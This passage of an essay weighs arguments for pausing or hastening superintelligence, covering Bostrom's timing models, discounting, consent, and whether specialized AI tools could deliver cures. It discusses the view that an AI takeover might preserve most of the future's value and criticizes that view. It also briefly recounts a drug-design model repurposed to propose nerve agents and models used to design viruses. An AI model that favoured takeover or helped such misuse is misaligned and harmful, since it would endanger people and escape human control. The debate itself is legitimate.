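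If Barnett is right, most of the future's value would survive an AI takeover, leaving the trade-off for people alive now. He thinks this trade-off favors speed if the risk of extinction is low, for example below 15 percent. He calls the usual case for delay speciesist, meaning that it favors our own species for no morally relevant reason. He accepts that someone could argue for delay on the grounds that AI would lack consciousness or create immense suffering, but says that supporters of a pause seldom make these arguments in detail.

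One critic answered that Barnett had given no evidence for his own strong claim that an AI civilization would be about as valuable as a human one. Another said that our descendants will share our genes and culture, and therefore much of what we care about, while AI systems that took over probably would not. Barnett replied that developers train AI on human writing, which would shape its values too. He added that nobody knows what an AI civilization would be like, so it could turn out better than ours as easily as worse.

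Not knowing whether an AI civilization would be better or worse than a human one is a weak reason to ignore the future, because the two would have to be almost exactly equal in value. Suppose an AI civilization would on average be 90 percent as valuable as a human one. A takeover would then destroy a tenth of the future's value instead of all of it, and the break-even for a year's delay would rise tenfold, from one in a billion to one in 100 million. For the break-even to reach 0.76 percentage points, the AI civilization's value would have to fall short of ours by only about one part in 7.6 million. A 20 percent chance that the AI had no experiences would be far more than enough to restore the case for safety, unless there were an equally good reason to think that AI lives would be better than human ones. By the same arithmetic, anyone who thought AI lives would be even slightly better should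 welcome a takeover, which few people would accept.

Barnett also doubted that most people care much about the survival of the species. He guessed that they would rather everyone alive had 100 years of utopia, then died painlessly and left the world to sentient aliens, than have everyone suffer for two years and die in pain before new humans replaced them. They probably would, but almost anyone would choose a happy century over two years of misery. A fairer test would offer the same happy century in both cases, with human descendants afterwards in only one.

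### Tiny probabilities and the distant future

Other critics agree that extinction would be an enormous loss but don't think a tiny change in its probability should decide the question. One opponent of a pause considered a five-year delay that lowered existential risk by 0.001 percentage points. On average, this would save about 82,000 of the people alive today, while more than 300 million people would die during the delay. But if humanity could last for a billion years, the reduction in risk would be 2,000 times what Bostrom's comparison requires to justify the delay.

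The opponent rejected this trade and compared the reasoning behind it to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades you to hand over your wallet by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth the money. Numbers this small are also hard to trust, because nobody could tell a pause that lowered the risk by 0.001 points from one that raised it by the same amount.

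But most supporters of a pause expect it to reduce risk much more. Someone in the same discussion thought a five-year pause would remove about ten points of risk, and the opponent said they would seriously consider supporting a pause that did. That is two points a year, which would justify the delay for people alive today even if AI could have prevented every death in the meantime. Counting future generations changes the answer only if a year's delay would remove more than a negligible amount of risk, but too little to justify the delay for people alive today. For example, if medicine could prevent most deaths, a reduction of a tenth of a point a year would be too small for the present generation alone, but far more than enough if future generations count.

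Discounting makes a much larger difference than most of these objections. If people valued each year 1 percent less than the one before, simply because it comes later, a billion years of good life would be worth only as much as about 100 years without discounting. If life after the launch would be far better than life now, a year's delay would lose about 1 percent of the total value, and the break-even would be about one percentage point. That is slightly stricter than the figure for people alive today. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent, the break-even would be about a tenth of a point. Bostrom correctly wrote that the loss from delay would remain enormous with some discounting, but even a low discount rate undermines his other conclusion, that safety matters millions of times more than speed.

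The problem with discounting is that it treats people who live later as mattering less. At 1 percent a year, a death 1,000 years from now counts about one twenty-thousandth as much as a death today. Ord finds it very troubling to defend progress on the grounds that society is impatient and neglects later losses.

The opponent of a pause discounted the future for a different reason, that people can't predict it far ahead. But uncertainty about how long humanity will last doesn't make its expected future short. Even a 1 percent chance of lasting a billion years gives humanity an expected future of at least 10 million years. The reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay would then be at most about one in 10 million. Uncertainty is a better reason to doubt that a pause would reduce the risk at all.

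### The dispute over counting only existing people

Habryka objected that the moral premise of Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing guaranteed its conclusion. The paper takes a person-affecting view, on which only the present generation matters. Habryka argued that if this is right, and only AI can save these people from death, then of course humanity should gamble everything on AI. He compared the view to the outlook of a sociopath who would kill anyone to get what they want. He also complained that the paper often states its conclusions without adding that they depend on this view. For example, it calls surgery the appropriate analogy for superintelligence without specifying that this is for someone who cares only about existing people.

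Bostrom replied that the assumption could hardly be more prominent, since it is in the subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". Habryka answered that existing people also care about the future of humanity, so readers can't tell from the subtitle that the paper leaves it out.

Counting only existing people settles less than Habryka suggested. Even in Bostrom's formula, which counts only them, using the world's actual death rate can lengthen the best wait from months to about a decade. The premise does mean that every death during a delay weighs heavily against waiting, however long humanity might last.

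They also disagreed about which view better matches how societies make decisions. Bostrom said voters and governments give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now, and not much to foreigners alive today. He thought they acted more as if they wanted to benefit existing citizens than as if they wanted to benefit all possible future people equally. Habryka pointed to climate policies designed for decades ahead and plans to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. He was also confident that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone in the world became infertile, even if everyone alive lived happily until they died.

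Bostrom answered that governments spend far less on such long-term projects than on amenities for people alive now, and often leave later generations with large debts. Another participant added that birth rates are falling worldwide and that greenhouse gas emissions keep rising despite decades of debate.

Habryka's infertility example is good evidence that people want humanity to continue, but not that they would give up much for it. Falling birth rates are weaker evidence to the contrary, because people can choose not to have children and still want humanity to survive. Bostrom is probably right that governments don't treat all possible people equally, but that doesn't make them indifferent to extinction. Habryka didn't claim that governments treat future people equally either, and he guessed that he doesn't himself.

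A person-affecting view can take some of this into account. Jan Kulveit, another critic, pointed out that existing people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. If the average person cared as much about humanity's survival as about their own, extinction would be twice as bad for people alive today as losing their own lives, and the highest break-even for a year's delay would fall from 0.76 points to 0.38.

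Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. In the 2026 paper he suggests that concern for family roughly cancels out, because it gives young people a reason to hurry for their parents' sake and old people a reason to wait for their grandchildren's. But wanting humanity to survive gives people of any age a reason for caution, and no matching preference favors speed.

The 2026 paper shocked Häggström, but Bostrom had already sketched the person-affecting argument for speed in 2003. If nobody then alive would see humanity settle the stars, he wrote, extinction would take about 40 years from each of some six billion people. He considered this a very large disaster, but comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. If some of them might live long enough to benefit, perhaps because medicine had stopped ageing, they would have far more to lose from both extinction and delay. A person-affecting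 utilitarian would then have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, as his later models do.

### Acting without knowing which view is right

Bostrom suggested that the person-affecting view might be one caucus in a "moral parliament". In this thought experiment, each moral view gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be right, and the delegates bargain over what to do. He didn't work out what the delegates would agree on.

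A simpler rule is to follow whichever view seems more likely, but someone who was 51 percent sure of the person-affecting view would then give no weight to future generations. Another rule is to count the years of life at stake on each view and multiply them by the chance that the view is right. If humanity could last a billion years, the impersonal view would nearly always decide the choice, even if it had only a 10 percent chance of being right. This rule has the same weakness as Pascal's mugging, because large enough stakes can outweigh a low chance that the view is right.

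A compromise is to treat human survival as equally important on both views. Reducing extinction risk then counts in full, while deaths during a delay count in proportion to the probability that the person-affecting view is right. If that probability is 60 percent, the break-even is 60 percent of 0.76 points, or about 0.46.

| Rule | Break-even for one year if the impersonal view has a 10% chance of being right | Break-even if it has a 40% chance |
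|---|---|---|
| Follow the likelier view | 0.76 points | 0.76 points |
| Treat survival as equally important on both views | 0.68 points | 0.46 points |
| Count the years of life at stake on each view | Less than 0.0001 points | Less than 0.0001 points |

The compromise seems the most reasonable of these because it counts future generations without letting their interests alone determine the answer. But it assumes that survival is equally important on both views, which nobody has shown, and a different assumption would give a different number.

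Delegates might reach a better deal by bargaining, because they want different things. Delegates for future generations lose almost nothing if cures come a few years earlier or later, so they could support any speed-up of medicine that didn't make extinction more likely. In return, they could ask for a longer pause before superintelligence is launched. Delegates for existing people would want that pause to come when safety research was progressing fastest, so that it added as much safety as possible for each year that people died waiting for cures.

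### The timing analysis that Bostrom left out

Bostrom had planned to work out the best launch date on the impersonal view as well. He put it off because the paper was already so long, and said he might never do it.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives a rough answer by weighing the risk of launching AGI against other threats to humanity's survival. Binder was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

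The table below applies the same formula to both views, starting from a 20 percent risk. For people alive today, it uses the world's actual death rate. For future generations, it uses an assumed 0.1 percent chance each year that other dangers end humanity.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait for people alive today | Best wait if future generations count |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 79 years |
| 10% | 11 years | 29 years |
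| 50% | 4.3 years | 7.1 years |
| 99% | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

The two views differ most when safety research is slow. If research cut the risk by 1 percent of its current level each year, waiting 79 years would lower it from 20 percent to about 9. That would be a great gain for future generations, but most people alive today would be dead by then. If researchers could halve the risk every year, the best waiting times under the two views would differ by less than three years.

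If future generations count, the best wait also depends on how dangerous the world is without superintelligence. If other dangers had a 1 percent chance of ending humanity each year instead of 0.1 percent, the best wait at 10 percent progress would fall from 29 years to about eight. Greenblatt fears a war or pandemic during a long delay, which is a similar reason not to wait. On the impersonal view, such dangers are a much stronger reason to hurry than the deaths that faster medicine could prevent.

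## Who may decide to take the risk, and is delay a harm?

The break-even figures and timing models count a death from disease during a pause the same as a death in a failed launch. They also add up gains and losses regardless of who would be affected or whether those people had agreed. Someone could accept every number and still believe that a government has no right to hold back a cure, or that a company has no right to risk other people's lives.

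### Is delaying a cure a harm?

Some opponents of slowing AI speak of an "invisible graveyard" of people whom faster progress would have saved. Tristan Harris, who co-founded a nonprofit that criticizes the technology industry, describes this argument in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*. On this view, he says, if AI can cure cancer, anyone who wants to slow it down is essentially letting people die. Harris lost his mother to cancer in 2018 and understands why the hope of a cure is so powerful, but he doubts that superintelligence could provide one.

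Most people think killing someone is worse than letting them die. Two commenters on Bostrom's 2026 paper disagreed about which of these pausing AI would resemble. One wrote that it would gravely harm billions of people by delaying medical progress, and the other replied that it would only deprive them of a benefit. People sue a factory whose emissions gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure.

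The opponent of a pause answered that stopping an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head would harm the patient. The opponent argued that governments would likewise use force to stop AI companies, whereas a scientist who retires only declines to help. The critic didn't think force made the difference, because a surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms the patient without forcing anyone. The critic added that a government that forced a scientist to retire would harm the scientist, but not the people who might have used the discovery.

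The opponent didn't see why lawsuits mattered, since the patient would be dead either way. The critic conceded that people who die of a disease are harmed, but still blamed the disease rather than whoever slowed the research. The underlying dispute was about the burden of proof, because a policy that harms people needs a stronger justification than one that fails to help them. The critic was willing to say that regulation has a cost in lives, and noted that Bostrom also writes of costs rather than harms.

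Neither comparison fits a government pause well. The surgeon's patient was about to get an operation that already existed and endangered nobody else. A pause would stop companies from building something that might lead to treatments but might also kill people who never agreed to the risk. But a scientist who retires makes a private choice, while a government would overrule researchers who want to continue and patients who want the results. The critic's point about forced retirement is also more convincing for one scientist than for a whole field, because a government that knowingly stopped everyone who could find a cure would seem partly responsible for the deaths that followed.

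A closer comparison is a laboratory developing a vaccine from a virus that could escape and cause a pandemic. If the government closes the laboratory until it is safer, patients lose something real and deserve a justification. But they had no right to a vaccine made at the risk of everyone else's lives. If the virus couldn't escape, closing the laboratory would be much more like stopping the surgeon. How badly a pause would wrong patients therefore depends on how dangerous AI is. Another commenter made this point about the opponent's cancer example, which assumes that developing the cure wouldn't seriously endanger anyone else.

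Whether delay is a harm also depends on what the government stops. Taking a working diagnostic system away from a hospital would be close to stopping the surgeon, while declining to fund a new one would be close to the scientist's retirement. A ban on training more powerful general systems falls in between.

The difference between killing and letting die gives companies a strong reason to hold back voluntarily, since a launch could kill people and waiting would only fail to help them. It applies differently to governments, which would be acting if they banned a launch but only allowing a company to act if they didn't. But governments have a basic duty to protect people from deadly risks that others impose on them, so allowing the launch would be more than a failure to help. If deaths from delay counted half as much as deaths from a launch, the highest break-even for a year's delay would fall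 from 0.76 percentage points to 0.38.

### Who gains from speed?

People who are old, sick, poor or miserable would gain more from speed than people who are young, healthy and comfortable. Bostrom points out that sick people, like old people, may not live to see a later launch, and that poor or miserable people have less to lose if a launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

Many theories of justice give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this would make the best launch date earlier, because the people whose interests would count for more are mostly those who would benefit from speed. He considers the objection that poor countries have younger populations, who might prefer to wait. But life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest, and a smaller gap remains when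 he compares how many years people already alive have left.

Whether the old or the young count as worse off depends on how length of life enters the comparison. Bostrom discusses four possibilities.

| What makes someone badly off | Whose interests gain weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Having few years left | Old and sick people | Earlier |
| Having lived few years so far | Young people | Later |
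| Having a short life in total | In rich countries, mostly older people | Earlier |
| Dying before about 70 | Young people | Much later |

Children in rich countries can expect decades of further medical progress, so on average they will probably live longer in total than people who are now about 80, even though those people have already survived so long. This explains the third row, but the pattern is less clear in poor countries because many children die young.

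Bostrom argues that having already lived longer does not by itself weaken a person's claim to treatment. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill both at 30. A single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. He thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to it, and most people would probably agree.

He also rejects what he calls the "full cup" view, that life beyond about 70 adds little because the person has already had a full life. He suspects people find this plausible because old age now often brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence. If AI restored youthful health, those reasons would disappear. Even today, many old people value extra time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health. People who made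 decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to live.

This is good evidence that life after 70 can be worth a great deal to the person living it, but it doesn't settle who should come first. An 85-year-old may love life and still think that a rescuer who can save only one person should choose a 20-year-old. Bioethicists call this the "fair innings" view, which gives priority to people who haven't yet had a normal lifespan. Bostrom points out in a footnote that the normal span would grow if people commonly lived to 500. But until AI makes such long lives possible, the view would favour the young, who have more reason to wait.

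A simplified society shows how much these choices matter. Suppose one person in ten is 80 and has a 5 percent chance of dying each year, while everyone else is in their thirties and has a 0.25 percent chance. Suppose also that AI would prevent all these deaths and give everyone the same very long life.

| Whose interests count | Break-even for one year of delay |
|---|---|
| Everyone's equally | 0.73 points |
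| The old person's twice as much | 1.11 points |
| Only those of people under 70 | 0.25 points |

Giving priority to the old raises the required fall in risk by about half, while the full cup view cuts it by about two-thirds. Anyone who says that justice for the worst off favours speed has to explain why having few years left is worse than having lived few years.

### Would the cures reach the poor?

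Bostrom's argument that poor people should want AI developed quickly depends on their getting the treatments. He says his paper doesn't cover some broader questions of distribution, such as whether the country that leads in AI would benefit most. One commenter listed several ways people could miss out, including capture by elites, exclusion of whole countries and slow spread of the treatments. The commenter then supposed that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got to live for 1,400 years. In that case, the average person's life expectancy would rise by about four hours, which could justify an extinction risk of only about one in 80,000.

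Even a much wider rollout than in the billionaire example could leave many people with no reason to accept the risk. Suppose the richer half of humanity got 1,000 extra years each and the poorer half got nothing. The average break-even for a year's delay would fall only from 0.73 points to about 0.70, because the gains to the rich would be so large. But the poorer half would share the danger and lose nothing by waiting, so they should welcome any delay that made extinction even slightly less likely, even if going faster would be better on average.

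Poor patients would have a reason to want speed if new drugs reached their countries late rather than never. If the drugs took ten years to arrive, as effective HIV treatment roughly did, a year's delay in discovering them would probably still delay their arrival by a year, though fewer of those now seriously ill would live to benefit. Governments could give poor patients more reason to want speed by agreeing before a launch to share the treatments, since people who expect to be left out have little reason to trust a promise made afterwards.

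### Who can consent for everyone?

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation, but surgeons normally need the patient's permission. In a comment on Bostrom's paper, Kulveit objected that the paper leaves out the patient's preferences and lets a utilitarian planner decide when to operate. He added that people want things that a count of healthy years misses, such as living in a world they understand. Another commenter thought that many people, religious or not, distrust the pursuit of immortality and might find such a world almost as unwelcome as the end of humanity.

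Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform it. The same analysis could help people choose about AI, whoever ought to have the final say. He expected the real decision would probably come from processes that were neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thought it was more useful to ask how people could nudge the outcome. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone permission to act on it. Another commenter pointed out that the surgery comparison is flawed because a failed operation kills one patient, while a failed launch would kill people who had refused it.

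Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology, has made consent central to his case against the AI companies. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a bridge that has started to open. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers, but Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has not asked the eight billion people whose lives a dangerous AI might threaten. Häggström accepts that advanced AI could do far more good than saving five minutes. The jump might be worth it for a passenger who will die without reaching a hospital, but the driver would still have to ask the others.

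Informed consent works well in medicine because each patient can refuse. If everyone on Earth could refuse an AI launch, a single objector could stop it, and the same rule would have blocked much of the technology that made people richer. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that consent without this individual veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because individuals can't opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed, though he says nothing like this exists.

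In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström set a more definite standard. He wrote that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he accused Bostrom of a "shockingly elitist mindset" for not mentioning consent. The omission is a serious gap in an argument based on an analogy with surgery, which normally requires the patient's consent. Bostrom's reply to Kulveit doesn't fill that gap, because it leaves open who ought to decide.

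National elections wouldn't meet Häggström's standard. Even if everyone in the United States and China voted on a launch, nearly four-fifths of humanity would have no say. No institution could hold a global vote, and many governments would not let their citizens vote freely. The demand for a majority may therefore be a ban in practice, the outcome Häggström wanted to avoid when he rejected individual vetoes.

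A ban would also bind people who didn't agree to it. Cancer patients have not consented to wait, and if a launch needed two-thirds of the vote, 60 percent of humanity could want it and still not get it. Defenders of a ban can answer that humanity could approve a launch later but could not undo extinction, though a later launch would not help people who die in the meantime. A better answer is that patients may usually risk their own lives but not other people's. For example, a dying person can volunteer for an experimental drug, but can't demand one whose manufacture might poison the whole town.

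This principle has limits, because people impose tiny risks on each other every time they drive. Häggström accepts that some chance of catastrophe is too small to need permission. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2 percent chance that AI causes extinction, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". He thinks that risk would be worth taking because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström considers present risks far above his own limit and warns against applying such a number to each new model separately, because the risks would add up.

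A majority vote could also favour a longer delay than a count of lives would. In the simplified society above, suppose that waiting a year would cut the risk of extinction by half a percentage point. Waiting would make each of the nine people in their thirties safer, so they would outvote the 80-year-old. But if that society had a million people, 7,250 would die during the delay, while the lower risk would save only 5,000 on average. Bostrom worries that this could happen repeatedly if the people who control the launch are never very old or very sick. A younger group with its own reasons to wait might take over before they grew old.

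The argument about consent is weaker against a company that delays its own product. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, partly because the pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but he thinks it could also continue after it was no longer needed or push AI work into the military. An international ban would cover more people and be harder to leave. One commenter answered that any realistic global pause would end once there was worldwide consensus to lift it. But requiring consensus would let holdouts keep the pause in place and hold back the cures.

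### What do people say they want?

Surveys from 2025 suggest that most Americans prefer caution. In a Gallup poll that spring, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 percent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible. In an October survey by the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, 64 percent said that superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe or should never be built, and 5 percent supported fast development with little regulation.

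Many of the same people want AI to help medicine. The Pew Research Center reported in September 2025 that about two-thirds of Americans thought AI should play at least a small role in developing new drugs. Someone can consistently hold both views if they expect useful drugs from systems that don't threaten humanity. But pollsters didn't ask how much risk people would accept for a cure, or how many deaths they would accept for more safety. The results show that Americans want caution, but not whether they would still want it if they believed Amodei's forecasts.

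One opponent of a pause gives such polls little weight because most respondents haven't thought about the subject for long, and notes that legislators, who have expert advisers, don't seem strongly in favour of pausing. But legislators also hear from companies that would lose money, so their reluctance is weak evidence of what informed voters would choose. Poll answers can also depend heavily on how a question is worded. When the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked people about human extinction in the plainest way, most didn't judge it uniquely bad, but many more did when the researchers drew attention to the long-term consequences. Reading about a dying patient first might well shift answers the other way.

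Häggström guesses that the average person, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would reject the question with an expletive. He may be right, but nobody has to weigh that choice until they or someone they love is ill.

### A patient who would rather wait

Emma Pierson, a professor who works on AI, wrote in a June 2026 Atlantic essay, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, that she hopes for delays in creating the superhuman AI that Amodei thinks could cut cancer deaths by 95 percent. At 20 she learned that she carried a mutation that greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. One in four women with the mutation get breast cancer by the age of 40, and her mother, who also carries it, was diagnosed at 45. Pierson had her ovaries removed at 35, a few weeks before the essay. Amodei had been her mentor when both hoped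 to use AI to detect cancer.

Pierson's reason is partly that she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon. AI learns fastest in fields such as chess, mathematics and coding, where it can experiment freely and see exactly what happens. Data on cancer come from slow experiments and trials, and researchers can't ethically try whatever they like on patients. Pierson writes that most of the AI experts in a survey she advised on expect slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do. She also thinks doctors and scientists aren't yet making full use of the AI systems they already have.

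She is certain that AI will contribute to a cure for cancer, and would welcome more powerful systems if that were all they did. But she mainly worries that they will change much else before institutions are ready. She cites Anthropic's release of its model Fable 5. The company feared that people would use the model to make biological weapons, so it temporarily blocked most basic questions about biology. That made the model less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. The US government then barred foreigners from using it, and Anthropic shut it down. In this case, moving fast without adequate safeguards also delayed medical use.

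The essay shows that a person with a strong interest in better cancer treatment can reasonably want AI to slow down. It is weaker evidence that such a person would give up a cure for safety, because Pierson doubts that slowing AI would mean giving one up. Her age matters too. Even if her risk of dying in the next year were 1 percent, about four times the average for Americans in their thirties, a year's delay would improve her own chances of survival if it cut the risk from AI by more than a percentage point. A patient with six months to live could gain nothing from that delay, and Pierson can't accept the risk of delay on that patient's behalf.

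## Could the cures come without the most dangerous systems?

A dying patient and a neighbour who doesn't want to risk building superintelligence are in conflict only if the cure depends on superintelligence. If special-purpose software and the AI that laboratories already have could produce most of the new medicine, governments could stop work on the riskiest systems and few patients would die as a result.

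The number of lives a pause would lose therefore depends on how much of the medical gain requires the systems it would stop. Suppose AI could eventually prevent every death, and that delaying this whole gain by a year would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.76 percentage points to break even. If tools the pause didn't restrict would bring three-quarters of the gain on the original schedule, the pause would delay only the last quarter, and the break-even reduction would be 0.19 points. If those tools would bring only a tenth of the gain, it would be 0.68 points.

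Supporters of a pause can point out that faster clinical trials and wider use of existing AI would still save lives during one, but these would save lives without a pause too, so they don't make up for the cures a pause delays. Faster trials could even increase the number of deaths a pause causes, because the pace of discovery matters more once trials no longer hold drugs up.

If a pause moved money and talent from general AI into medical tools, as its more optimistic supporters expect, that shift would prevent some of the deaths the pause would otherwise cause.

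### Tools instead of AGI

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, makes a detailed case for separating the cures from the most dangerous systems. He describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks people can keep control of systems that have only one or two of these, which he calls "Tool AI". AlphaGo, for example, beat the best human players of the board game Go but can do nothing else. He wants governments to allow Tool AI while blocking systems that combine all three.

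In the "Engineering the future" chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes giving better tools to the millions of human scientists who already exist. He writes that medicine doesn't need "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses". He expects that if governments capped the size of AI models, companies would put their resources into making smaller ones better and more specialized.

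Aguirre admits that curing all diseases would take longer this way, and calls that a real drawback. He accepts it for two reasons. New medicines would be of little use if AI led to a global war or the collapse of society. And people can always build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, and almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits. The second reason is sound for a short wait, since less than 1 percent of the world's people die each year, but it fails for a wait of 30 years, because a large share of the people now alive would be dead by then.

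### What the proposals would stop

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. In the preamble, the institute accepts that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. The table compares the statement with three other proposals.

| Proposal | What would stop | What medicine could keep |
|---|---|---|
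| The 2023 pause letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months | Existing models and most specialized ones |
| The 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence, until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it | Everything short of superintelligence |
| Aguirre's plan | Training or running AI above set limits on computing power | Specialized tools under lighter rules, and general models below the limits |
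| Yudkowsky and Soares's ban | Advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms | Small projects, and larger ones under international monitoring |

These proposals would leave researchers with very different tools, though none is a general ban on medical AI. As written, the 2025 statement would stop the least, but a government would have to halt development before reaching the statement's limit, because nobody can be sure before training a model how capable it will be. Keep the Future Human sets the limit for general ability at about human level, which would rule out the much more capable AI in Amodei's forecast.

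Limits on computing power would affect biology less than they might seem to. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit laboratory in California, trained Evo 2, one of the largest AI models in biology, on DNA from across the tree of life. The training took roughly a tenth of the computing power that outsiders estimate for GPT-4. A cap anywhere near GPT-4's level, the level named in the 2023 letter, would have allowed it.

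Yudkowsky and Soares's ban would be much tighter. They suggest nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and Evo 2's developers used more than 2,000. Inspectors could still approve a project like Evo 2, but the ban on algorithm research would be harder to work around, because protein models and chatbots share many methods. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that he might allow one exception, for AI trained only on biology and biotechnology, not on text from the internet, and not to the point where it could talk or plan. He added that he would drop the exception if it complicated matters at all.

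Even a pause aimed only at dangerous systems could also restrict useful ones. Bostrom warns that badly written rules might slow helpful applications and add paperwork without reducing the real risks. A hospital that needed a licence for each software update would lose time even if the law was not aimed at medicine.

### What tools have achieved

Medicine can already gain from AI without AGI, since AlphaFold and the AI-assisted drugs now in late trials all came from specialized systems. In 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also used specialized AI to design antibiotics from scratch. They made 24 of the designs. Seven worked against bacteria in the laboratory, and two reduced drug-resistant infections in mice.

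Some of the largest immediate gains may come from AI that already exists. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists using AI found 29 percent more breast cancers than those without it, with 44 percent fewer readings of scans. Finding more cancers doesn't always save lives, since some would never have caused harm. Hospitals could use the same software during any of the pauses above.

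These achievements are real but small compared with the forecasts, and the antibiotics have not yet cured anyone. Judging by this record, a pause would preserve most of what AI has done for patients so far and delay gains that nobody has demonstrated.

Specialized and general AI are also becoming harder to separate. In 2025, researchers from Google and Yale took Gemma, a general language model, and trained it further on data from individual cells. The resulting model predicted that an existing drug, silmitasertib, would make some tumours easier for the immune system to recognize, and experiments on human cells supported the prediction. A pause on new general models would affect medical researchers who build on them, though only slightly at first, because they could keep adapting existing models.

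### Could tools end ageing?

AI tools are least likely to deliver the largest promised benefits, such as slowing ageing. Researchers on ageing have no equivalent of the data that AlphaFold learned from. They don't agree on how to measure a person's biological age, and ageing involves processes that affect every organ. Someone would have to decide which processes to study, invent new methods and connect results from many fields. In Amodei's forecast, AI does that work itself, which requires the autonomy and generality that Aguirre wants to prohibit.

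Aguirre proposes combining several limited tools into a system that people can follow and control. The whole could be very capable even though no part was close to AGI. This might work well if people had to approve only the main decisions, since the system would lose speed each time it waited for them. But much of medical research consists of waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond, so a scientist who took a day to approve a six-month experiment would hardly delay the result.

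One reader of Bostrom's paper thought the debate rested on a false choice between a superintelligence that solves everything and no hope without one. The reader expected less autonomous AI to bring very ambitious benefits, including better judgment about which risks to take, but worried that only a superintelligence might be able to stop the spread of destructive technology. The reader asked whether there were any other obstacles that only a superintelligence could overcome.

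Nobody yet knows whether ageing is such an obstacle. If it is, we would need the dangerous systems to get the benefit that matters most in Bostrom's models, the rise in remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Tools could still prevent many deaths from particular diseases, so a pause would delay most of the extra centuries of life but much less of the ordinary medicine.

### The danger from biology models

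Tools that help biologists make medicines can also help people make weapons. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had changed a drug-design program to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. The program proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX and others predicted to be more toxic. The researchers made none of the molecules, and making such chemicals is much harder than proposing them.

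Viruses are more worrying because they can spread. In 2025, scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute used versions of the Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. About 300 designs yielded 16 working viruses. These viruses can't infect people, and others like them may one day treat infections that antibiotics can't. As a precaution, the models' developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the original training data. Someone with enough skill could try to train the models on those viruses.

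*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) argues that software well below superintelligence will be essential to progress in biotechnology and will also spread its dangers. In the extreme case, one capable fanatic could kill everyone before superintelligence mattered. It also argues that the more dangerous biotechnology becomes, the less extra risk superintelligence can add. This is true, but the reduction is usually small. If biotechnology had a 10 percent chance of causing extinction and superintelligence a separate 20 percent chance, superintelligence would still add 18 percentage points to the total risk, instead of 20.

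Stopping general AI while biology tools improve therefore has a drawback. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could reduce most other dangers, so delaying it could leave people exposed to synthetic biology for longer. He concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with all the others, and to raise it if not. The same biology tools would probably exist without a pause, so only the longer exposure counts against pausing.

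Aguirre answers "a clear…maybe" when asked whether people could manage the risks of powerful tools. He thinks improved versions of current safeguards may be enough when a company controls access to its model, but that anyone who can download a model can usually remove them. He would restrict what developers may release, much as governments restrict information about nuclear weapons. University laboratories rely heavily on free biology models, so such restrictions could also slow medicine. Anthropic's temporary block on biology questions to Fable 5 shows how hard it is to stop the few people who want weapons without also blocking doctors.

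### If ageing became treatable before launch

If AI tools improved medicine, that would also change how long people should wait for superintelligence. In Bostrom's models, the main reason to launch it sooner is that people might die while waiting. An anti-ageing treatment that arrived during a pause would make waiting much safer.

To test this, Bostrom supposes that the yearly death rate drops to 0.07 percent as soon as AGI exists, before anyone deploys it widely. He otherwise expects that rate only after a successful launch. The table gives the best length of pause if AGI were available today and safety research followed the schedule described earlier, with fast early progress that soon slows. People discount the future by 3 percent a year in the first two columns of results and by 1.5 percent in the last.

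| Starting risk | Death rate stays at 2.5% | Death rate falls to 0.07% | Death rate falls and people discount less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
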